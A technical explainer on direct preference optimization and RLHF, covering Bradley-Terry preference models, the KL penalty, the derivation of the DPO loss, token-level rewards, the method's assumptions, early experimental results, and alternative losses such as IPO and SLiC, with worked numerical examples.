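# Direct preference optimization and related objectives: theory and estimation

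## Preference data, reward models and the KL penalty

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a response that a judge chose, and one that the judge rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. DPO dates from 2023 and derives from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO and many of its variants inherit RLHF's assumptions about how judges choose and its way of limiting how far a model can move from the reference model, so most of this section concerns RLHF.

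### Policies and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over whole responses y to a prompt x.

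Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to compute with, so everyone works with logarithms, and the product becomes a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. Each further token adds its own log-probability, which is at most zero, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones regardless of quality. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so training cannot make one response more likely without making some other response less likely.

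A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for "wins" and "loses"). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one suggests saying you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The triple doesn't record how much better the chosen response is, or whether either response is good.

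*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known early dataset of this kind, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Preference labels like these are noisy. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller, to limit costs.

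### From rewards to probabilities

To learn from noisy choices one needs a model of the noise. Nearly all of this literature starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a scalar reward r(x,y) and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Here it turns the gap between two responses' rewards into the probability that a judge picks the first, so the gap is the log-odds of that choice. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the judge picks the first response with probability 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

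One way to justify the formula, which Zeng and colleagues take from the economics of choice, is to suppose that the judge perceives each reward plus a random disturbance and picks whichever total is larger. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, the sigmoid follows exactly. On this reading the InstructGPT agreement rate says something about typical gaps. Two judges who each pick the better response with probability 0.84 agree about 73% of the time, and 0.84 corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6. (This supposes that all pairs have the same gap, which they surely don't.)

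Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same choice probability, 0.73, as rewards of 2 and 1. Adding any amount f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves all the choice probabilities for that prompt unchanged, so preference data identify rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this ambiguity is harmless for training, since two reward functions that differ by such a constant lead to the same optimal policy. The constant raises the score of every policy equally. However, rewards of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another do not show which answer is better. Preference data do identify the scale of the rewards, because doubling the gap from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

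### Fitting a reward model

Maximum likelihood is the standard way of estimating the rewards: choose the reward function under which the observed labels would have been most probable. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimize, the logistic loss,

L(r) = − average of log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

A pair that the reward function ranks correctly with a gap of 1 contributes 0.31 to the average loss, a tie contributes 0.69, and a pair ranked wrongly by the same gap contributes 1.31. Suppose 100 judges compare the same two responses and 73 pick the first. The loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or about 0.99, where the predicted probability of preferring the first response equals the observed 73%.

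The empirical loss is the average loss over the dataset, and the population loss is the average over the true distribution of prompts, responses and judgments. Most of the theory is about the population loss, although nobody can compute it.

In practice the reward function is a neural network. Developers take the language model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study on summarizing Reddit posts, trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

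### The penalty for moving away

A fitted reward model is reliable only for responses somewhat like those in its data. A policy that maximizes the reward and nothing else can drift to responses with high scores and low quality, a failure known as over-optimization. The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model:

KL(π || π_ref) = sum over y of π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

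The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio, the change in a response's log-probability since the reference, and the KL divergence is its average over responses drawn from the policy. The full objective, for a reward r and a weight β, is to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

with prompts drawn from a dataset and responses from the policy itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already combined a reward model fitted to human choices with a penalty of this form.

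To see what β does, suppose there are two possible responses, A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5.

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At β = 1, always answering A is worse than not training, and the best policy gives A a probability of about 0.73. At β = 0.1, the best policy almost always answers A. The penalty is also asymmetric. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference, but dropping a response that is likely under the reference adds only a finite amount.

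*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

### What two-stage RLHF costs

Two-stage RLHF puts these pieces in sequence: fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then optimize the policy against it with the KL penalty. (Some authors count supervised fine-tuning as a stage of its own and speak of three.)

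The first stage is ordinary supervised learning, and its main expense is the labels. The summarization study needed thousands of hours of labellers' time.

The second stage is harder to run because sampling a token is a discrete step, so the developer cannot simply differentiate the objective and follow the gradient. The usual tool is reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy while keeping each update small. Each round samples prompts, generates complete responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to each token as β times that token's log-ratio. PPO also trains a value model, which predicts the reward to come from a partial response. A full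 run therefore involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

For the 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model, this stage took about 320 GPU-days. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 60 petaflop/s-days for reinforcement learning, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Reinforcement learning therefore used about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% as much as pretraining. For most groups, the main obstacles were keeping several large models in memory, generating text inside the training loop and finding settings that kept training from diverging, rather than raw compute. One of those settings is the penalty weight β. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05 for PPO, and 0.0325 with larger reward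 models, which are harder to over-optimize.

### Direct methods, 2023 to 2026

Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley-Terry model, one can write the logistic loss in terms of the policy's log-ratios. A single round of supervised-style training on the preference pairs can therefore replace both the reward model and reinforcement learning. The developer generates no responses during training. Because the reference model is frozen, the developer can also compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which cuts peak memory by about half according to Lambert's *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training.

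Lambert, who worked on several open models that use DPO, recalls that the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that finding data and settings that worked took until about that autumn. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted many imitators.

By 2025 DPO had become one step in a longer training sequence, and developers place it at different points. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Post-training took about nine days for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, compared with 47 for pretraining. *Ministral 3* (2026), from Mistral, puts DPO last and describes an online variant, in which the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a separate reward model ranks them. Mistral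 found this significantly better than offline DPO on a fixed dataset, and useful against responses that loop endlessly, which it automatically counts as the loser.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on an openly documented Swiss model family, describes using both online and offline DPO. Online DPO alone worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but gave short, brittle responses at 70 billion, so the team ran offline DPO first on the larger model. Average scores on their development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. The online run for the larger model finished in under 12 hours but used 144 nodes of a supercomputer, so direct methods can now require substantial compute.

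Few of these pairs now record a human choice. For Apertus, 24 models wrote the offline responses, another model scored them, and each of the 245,898 pairs combines the highest-scoring response with the lowest. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs were labeled without any judgment of the individual responses, with a 32-billion-parameter model writing the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model the rejected one. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with a user's mistaken view) more than doubled after DPO, and training on these pairs alone raised it more than training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The mathematics still treats such labels as samples from a preference distribution, although it is now harder to say whose preferences they represent.

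Values of β from different recipes can be compared only after accounting for length normalization. Xu and colleagues report β = 25 for the offline run and 0.1 for the online one, but the offline loss divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, so the two values are equivalent for a response of 250 tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a small model, also uses a length-normalized β, set to 5, for 140 updates of 128 pairs each.

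Not everyone relies on direct methods. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) centres post-training on reinforcement learning across many environments, although Lambert notes that the recipe also had an offline stage based partly on DPO. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists a separate reward model used for RLHF among its released checkpoints. The likely reason for caution, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), is that a fixed set of pairs may never show the mistakes that a model makes only when continuing its own text. Lambert's informed opinion, which is not based on a controlled comparison, is that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most large labs have the engineers to use methods that could produce better models.

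### Three ways to go wrong

A model trained on preferences may fall short of the best possible model because the preference model is wrong, the policy class is too limited, or there is too little data. Collecting more data fixes only the third problem.

The Bradley-Terry model rests on a strong assumption that differences in reward add up. If judges prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, the model implies that they prefer A to C with probability 0.88. If the true probability is 0.6, the preference model is misspecified, because no reward function fits all three probabilities. Collecting more labels would only give stronger evidence of the misfit.

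The policy class is the set of distributions that the network can represent as its parameters vary. The theory behind DPO usually assumes that this set contains the ideal policy, which is then called realizable. A real network shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, so an adjustment that improves the fit to one pair may worsen the fit to another. The trained policy is then a compromise that depends on the loss and on which pairs are common in the data.

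Finite data cause estimation error. For the earlier pair of responses with a true gap of 1, a hundred independent labels narrow the preference probability to roughly 0.64 to 0.82, and the gap to between about 0.6 and 1.5. Ten thousand labels reduce the uncertainty tenfold. Real datasets have one label for most pairs, so the estimate depends on the network generalizing from each pair to similar ones. This works only where similar pairs exist, and extra labels on the same narrow range of responses add little information about responses outside it.

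## How DPO is derived and what it assumes

DPO starts from a formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty. The formula gives one policy for each reward function, and it can be inverted to compute a reward for which a given policy is optimal. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and obtained a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model.

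### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt x and a reward function r, and let π be any probability distribution over responses. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, so the penalized objective is a single average over responses drawn from π:

E[r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β E[log (π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))].

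This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum

Z(x) = sum over y of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π∗).

The partition function Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on π, so only the KL term is left to optimize. That term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π∗, so π∗ is the unique optimum. Any other policy scores lower on the objective by β times its KL divergence from π∗. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for π∗ from earlier work, some of it from 2007.

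The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The example below uses a prompt with three possible responses and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
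| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the fifth column. The objective is log 2.79 = 1.03 at the optimum, 0.70 for a policy that stays at the reference, and 0.39 for one that always answers C. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.03 here, so B loses a little probability even though its reward of 1 is above the reference model's average of 0.7.

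Training is still necessary even though the optimum π∗ has a formula, because the formula includes Z(x), a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, this sum has about 10^470 terms, and there is no efficient way to sample from π∗ without it. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, therefore describe the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF as distillation, because it fits a model that can generate one token at a time to a target that nobody can sample from directly.

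### From the optimum to the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π∗ and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log (π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

In the example, adding 1.03 to the three log-ratios gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Even without knowing Z, one could recover the differences between rewards, because the log-ratios are also 1 apart.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only these differences. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

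P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log (π∗(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log (π∗(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))).

For C against A, the difference is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The reference model makes C 0.4 times as probable as A, and the optimum makes it 2.96 times as probable, so the odds of C against A grow by a factor of 7.4. At β = 1, that factor is also the odds that a judge picks C over A.

So far π∗ is unknown. The last step puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place and chooses θ by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

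L(θ) = − average of log σ(β log (π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

The quantity inside σ is the margin. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model.

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that statisticians already used this kind of cancellation. Contrastive estimation fits a model whose normalizing sum is too large to compute. It trains the model to pick the right item from a few candidates, and the sum cancels because they all share it. DPO does this with two candidates, but the method also works with more. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, the probability that a judge picks a response as best is proportional to exp(reward). The judge then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on, and Z(x) cancels at every pick.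 In the example, the ranking C, B, A has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

The loss has no separate penalty term, and β instead scales the log-ratios into rewards. A preference probability of 0.88 requires a reward margin of 2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 2/β. This means the odds between the responses must change from their reference value by a factor of about 55 at β = 0.5, and about 485 million at β = 0.1. A small β therefore lets the same labels move the policy much further.

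### The gradient and its weight

Write m for the margin. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β σ(−m) [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. (Because the two share parameters, the actual result can differ.) The weight σ(−m) is the probability that the policy's own implied preferences assign to the wrong answer. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. A pair that the policy has learned to rank correctly with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, and a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. (An appendix of the DPO paper prints the weight with the two responses swapped. The version in the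 main text is the right one.)

The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose that judges prefer C to A with probability p. Labels for C push the margin m up with strength p σ(−m), and labels for A push it down with strength (1 − p) σ(m). The net push is p − σ(m), so the margin stops moving when σ(m) = p. With p = 0.88, it settles at 2, the true difference in reward. If a pair has just one label, there is no opposing label to balance it, and nothing in the loss itself stops the margin from growing.

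As a baseline, Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weight. On summarization, the trained model produced long strings of the word "when". They concluded that the weight matters. It probably does, but the baseline also dropped the reference model, so the comparison does not isolate the weight's effect.

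### The implicit reward

Any policy, paired with a reference model, defines an implicit reward equal to β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's. This explains the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". After training, one can use the two models to score and rank responses that neither of them generated.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that nothing is lost by considering only rewards of this form, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function leaves the choice probabilities unchanged and makes the function exactly β times a log-ratio. In the example, (0, 1, 2) becomes (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97). They also show that among reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, exactly one has this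 form. An implicit reward of zero means that the response is as likely as it was under the reference model, which is little evidence of its quality.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive the log-ratio differently, without mentioning a KL penalty. They assume that the judge's preferences reflect the ratio between a target policy and the reference model, raised to the power β. They prove that the log-ratio, up to a constant, is the only form of reward for which fitting the preferences recovers the target. In a synthetic test built to satisfy this assumption, DPO came closer to the target than four other losses. The result depends heavily on the assumption, though. If preferences reflected the target policy itself, the right reward would be β log π(y|x), with no reference model.

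### The token-level reading

The derivation treats a response as a single choice, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat the derivation at the level of tokens. Let s be the prompt plus the tokens so far, a the next token, and s′ the text after adding it. For the optimal policy,

β log (π∗(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V∗(s′) − V∗(s).

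Here r(s,a) is the reward for the token itself, which is zero before the last token if the judge rates only complete responses. V∗(s) is the soft value of a partial response, which is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β) over continuations sampled from the reference model. It is a kind of average of future reward that gives more weight to better continuations. It equals β log Z(x) at the prompt and zero after the last token.

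Suppose that response A in the example is the single token "No", while B and C both begin with "Yes" and differ in their second token. The reference model generates "Yes" with probability 0.5, and then completes B with probability 0.6 or C with probability 0.4. The soft value after "Yes" is log(0.6e + 0.4e²) = 1.523, compared with 1.027 at the prompt. The log-ratio of "Yes" should therefore be the difference, 0.496, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.82. Although "Yes" receives no reward itself, its probability rises because of the rewards that can follow it. The token that completes C has a log-ratio of 2 − 1.523 = 0.477, and the two log-ratios add up to 0.973, the log-ratio of C in the table.

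Over a whole response, each intermediate soft value is added once and subtracted once, so only the one at the prompt remains. Both responses share that value, so it cancels when they are compared, and the DPO loss is unchanged. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this cancellation depends on the objective. Theirs values each token by how well the reference model would do from there. The partition function at each token then depends on the text so far, which differs between the two responses, so it does not cancel. They can still eliminate it, but the loss must then include a KL term for each token.

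A reward model only has to score finished responses, but at the token level a DPO policy must also encode a soft value function, because its probability for "Yes" has to reflect how well every continuation of "Yes" is likely to turn out. Blondel and colleagues prove that this is possible in principle by giving an exact one-to-one map between rewards for whole responses and next-token scores, in which each score is the token's reward plus the soft value of the text that follows. A policy that generates one token at a time can therefore, in principle, represent any distribution over responses. However, computing the scores from the rewards means working backwards from the end of every possible response, and a network trained on preference pairs has to approximate the result.

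Preferences between complete responses do not identify the rewards of single tokens. Shifting reward from one token to another leaves every choice probability unchanged as long as each response's total stays the same. The token-level implicit rewards are one of many solutions, and they credit each token with how much it changes the response's prospects.

This credit seems to carry some information. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Reddit summaries, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward dropped at the altered tokens and changed little elsewhere. This is a single hand-picked example, with a few more in an appendix. They also tested the theory's prediction that searching for the most probable response under a DPO policy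 amounts to searching for the best one. Keeping the five most probable partial responses at each step, instead of one, raised win rates by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the implicit reward.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) builds on this reading and uses DPO to estimate token rewards. It assumes that a response's reward is a linear combination of its tokens' rewards, and it cautions that the quality of the training data limits the quality of the estimate.

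### The premises, one by one

The DPO loss is well defined for any set of labelled pairs, but showing that its minimizer is π∗ requires four premises, which are used at different steps of the derivation.

**Bradley-Terry preferences.** The derivation holds for any reward function up to the formula for the reward. It then uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn reward differences into choice probabilities. If preferences don't follow this model, the loss still has a minimizer, but there may be no reward for which that minimizer is optimal in the intended sense.

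The formula for π∗ comes from optimizing over all distributions, so replacing π∗ with π_θ assumes that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces π∗ on every prompt. If none does, DPO and two-stage RLHF can produce different policies, because they measure the remaining error differently.

**Enough data on every relevant pair.** If the dataset compares only responses A and B, the loss fixes the odds between them but does not involve a third response, C. A policy that never answers C and one that answers C 99% of the time can have exactly the same loss. Won and colleagues state a strong form of the requirement, in which the dataset is so large that its chosen and rejected responses cover all possible responses. Under Bradley-Terry, chains of comparisons are enough, because labels for A against B and for B against C also determine the difference between A and C, provided each comparison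 has enough labels to estimate its probability accurately. The responses do not have to come from the reference model, although Rafailov and colleagues recommend that they do.

The theory describes the policy that exactly minimizes the loss, so it assumes that training finds that policy. In practice, developers stop training after a fixed number of steps, which may not be enough to find it.

When all four premises hold, minimizing the population loss yields π∗. The loss is lowest when σ(m) equals the true choice probability on every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the margins then equal the true reward differences. Because comparisons connect every response to the others, the implicit reward equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, and because probabilities sum to one, π∗ is the only policy that fits. Two-stage RLHF would reach the same policy with a perfect reward model and a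 perfect optimizer, but the two methods can take different paths to it, and they respond differently when a premise fails.

Other sources list the premises differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Bradley-Terry, sufficient capacity, preferences drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and a fixed, reasonable reference model. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep Bradley-Terry but relax the other premises for a related method. They allow the policy class to miss the target by a bounded amount and the dataset to be finite. They also require the trained policy to be near the best one only on average, so it can have large errors on a few difficult pairs. They argue that DPO needs the optimal policy to give each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, but the derivation above doesn't use this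 condition.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their default settings were β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

The most controlled task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, which made it possible to measure directly how well each method traded reward against KL divergence. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave 150,000 pairs. Across 22 training runs, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat versions of PPO that had access to the classifier itself. A bad reward model could not explain that result, which indicates that PPO was falling short as an optimizer. The continuation with the higher classifier score was always labelled as preferred, so the labels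 had none of the randomness that Bradley-Terry assumes, and DPO evidently worked without that assumption holding exactly.

The summarization task used the Reddit data from OpenAI's 2020 study and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with β = 0.5 and almost no tuning. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO's performance also dropped less when sampling was more random. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with these raters on 67% of judgments, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (65%).

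For dialogue, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses in the test set. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. They used this sampling method as a substitute for PPO because the public PPO model they tried did no better than the base model. The dialogue result is therefore weak evidence about how DPO compares with well-run reinforcement learning.

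Rafailov and colleagues also tested the summarization models on news articles, which neither had seen in training. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. They called this initial evidence that DPO generalizes as well as PPO. Later work has been less favourable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, since updated to cover work up to September 2025) rates DPO as weak on unfamiliar prompts and two-stage RLHF as strong. It recommends DPO for well-defined tasks and tight budgets, and RLHF for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning.

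## Other losses and other penalties

DPO's logistic loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and the logarithm in its implicit reward comes from the KL penalty. A developer can replace the loss or the penalty independently, which gives a new objective and usually a different ideal policy.

### One form for many losses

DPO's loss on a labelled pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), which depends on the policy only through the margin m. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces this function with a general function ℓ(m). It treats reward modelling as binary classification, in which the model predicts which of two responses the judge picked. Statistics has many classification losses, and each becomes a preference objective when the margin replaces the reward difference. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) starts from the same form but allows any score in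 place of the implicit reward.

Tang and colleagues prove that minimizing such a loss gives the same policy as two-stage RLHF with a reward model fitted using the same ℓ. They mainly require that ℓ slopes downward at zero, so that training begins by favouring the chosen response. One can therefore find out what an objective estimates by working out what reward its loss function estimates.

The three best-known members of the family are DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO, with a squared loss), and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC, with a hinge loss). The last column of the table below gives the margin that minimizes the population loss on a single pair when judges pick the first response with probability p.

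| Objective | Loss ℓ(m) | Slope ℓ′(m) | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | −σ(−m) | log(p/(1 − p)) |
| IPO | (m − 1/2)² | 2m − 1 | p − 1/2 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 below m = 1, then 0 | 1 if p > 1/2, −1 if p < 1/2 |

The slope of a loss replaces DPO's −σ(−m) in the gradient, so training raises the margin when the slope is negative. Here are the losses at four margins, with their slopes in brackets.

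| Margin | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 (−0.73) | 2.25 (−3) | 2 (−1) |
| 0 | 0.69 (−0.50) | 0.25 (−1) | 1 (−1) |
| 1 | 0.31 (−0.27) | 0.25 (+1) | 0 (corner) |
| 5 | 0.01 (−0.01) | 20.25 (+9) | 0 (0) |

The losses differ most at large margins. At a margin of 5, DPO still pushes the margin up very weakly, and SLiC no longer pushes it in either direction. IPO pushes it down strongly, even though the policy ranks the pair correctly.

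DPO estimates the log-odds that judges pick the first response, IPO estimates the probability minus one half, and SLiC estimates only which response the majority prefers. If 73% of judges pick the first response, the margin that minimizes the loss is about 1 for DPO, 0.23 for IPO and 1 for SLiC. If 51% do, the margins are 0.04, 0.01 and 1. The exponential loss e^(−m), which Tang and colleagues list among the unused candidates, has its minimum at half the log-odds, so on a single pair it leads to the same policy as DPO with β doubled.

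The original SLiC hinge loss, in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), has no reference model. It compares the raw log-probabilities of the two responses, and the model is kept near its starting point by a separate supervised term, −λ log π_θ(y_ref|x), where y_ref is a good example response and λ is a weight. Tang and colleagues leave out that term and measure the hinge relative to the reference model, as does *BPO* (2024). On Reddit summaries, human raters preferred a 770-million-parameter SLiC model to OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. The SLiC summaries were slightly longer, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model had labelled the training pairs, so the result can't be credited to the loss alone. When Zhao, Joshi and colleagues trained directly on the human comparisons instead, the summaries kept getting longer during training.

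### The same β means different things

When p is close to one half, the log-odds are about 4(p − 1/2), four times IPO's target of p − 1/2. For weak preferences, IPO therefore behaves like DPO with a β four times as large. The gap widens for stronger preferences. With p = 0.73 and β = 0.1, DPO changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000, and IPO by a factor of 10.

Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by expanding the loss around the reference model, where m = 0. The first-order term pushes the policy towards chosen responses. The second-order term is a penalty proportional to the squared difference in log-ratios, and it limits how far the policy moves. Early in training, every smooth loss in the family therefore approximates the squared loss, and the ratio of its second derivative to its first determines the strength of the penalty.

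This squared term is related to the KL penalty but differs from it. The gradient of the KL divergence has the same squared form, but it averages over responses that the current policy generates, whereas the loss averages over responses in the dataset. In a summarization experiment, the squared term and the KL divergence rose together while β was large and the policy stayed close to the reference. With a small β, the policy moved further away and the squared term tracked the KL divergence poorly.

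### Deriving IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive IPO without assuming that responses have scalar rewards. They start from preference probabilities and define a general objective, ΨPO. Let μ be the comparison policy, the distribution that generated the responses in the dataset. The policy should maximize

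E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′ | x))] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where y comes from π, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function.

If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first term is the expected reward minus a constant, and the objective is the one behind both RLHF and DPO. This Ψ is very steep near 0 and 1. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the objective, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. If judges always prefer one response to another, the reward difference is infinite and the KL penalty has no effect at any β. (The same goes for a pair with a single label.)

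IPO sets Ψ(q) = q. The policy then maximizes its probability of beating a response from μ, minus the KL penalty. Write w(y) for the probability that y beats a random response from μ. This win rate plays the part of the reward, so the formula for the optimal policy carries over:

π∗(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(w(y)/β).

Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses under IPO can change by at most a factor of e^(1/β) from their value under the reference model. Suppose the reference model and μ each give two responses equal probability, and judges always prefer the first. DPO's ideal policy always gives the first response, for any β. IPO's gives it with probability 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, so β still controls how far the policy moves.

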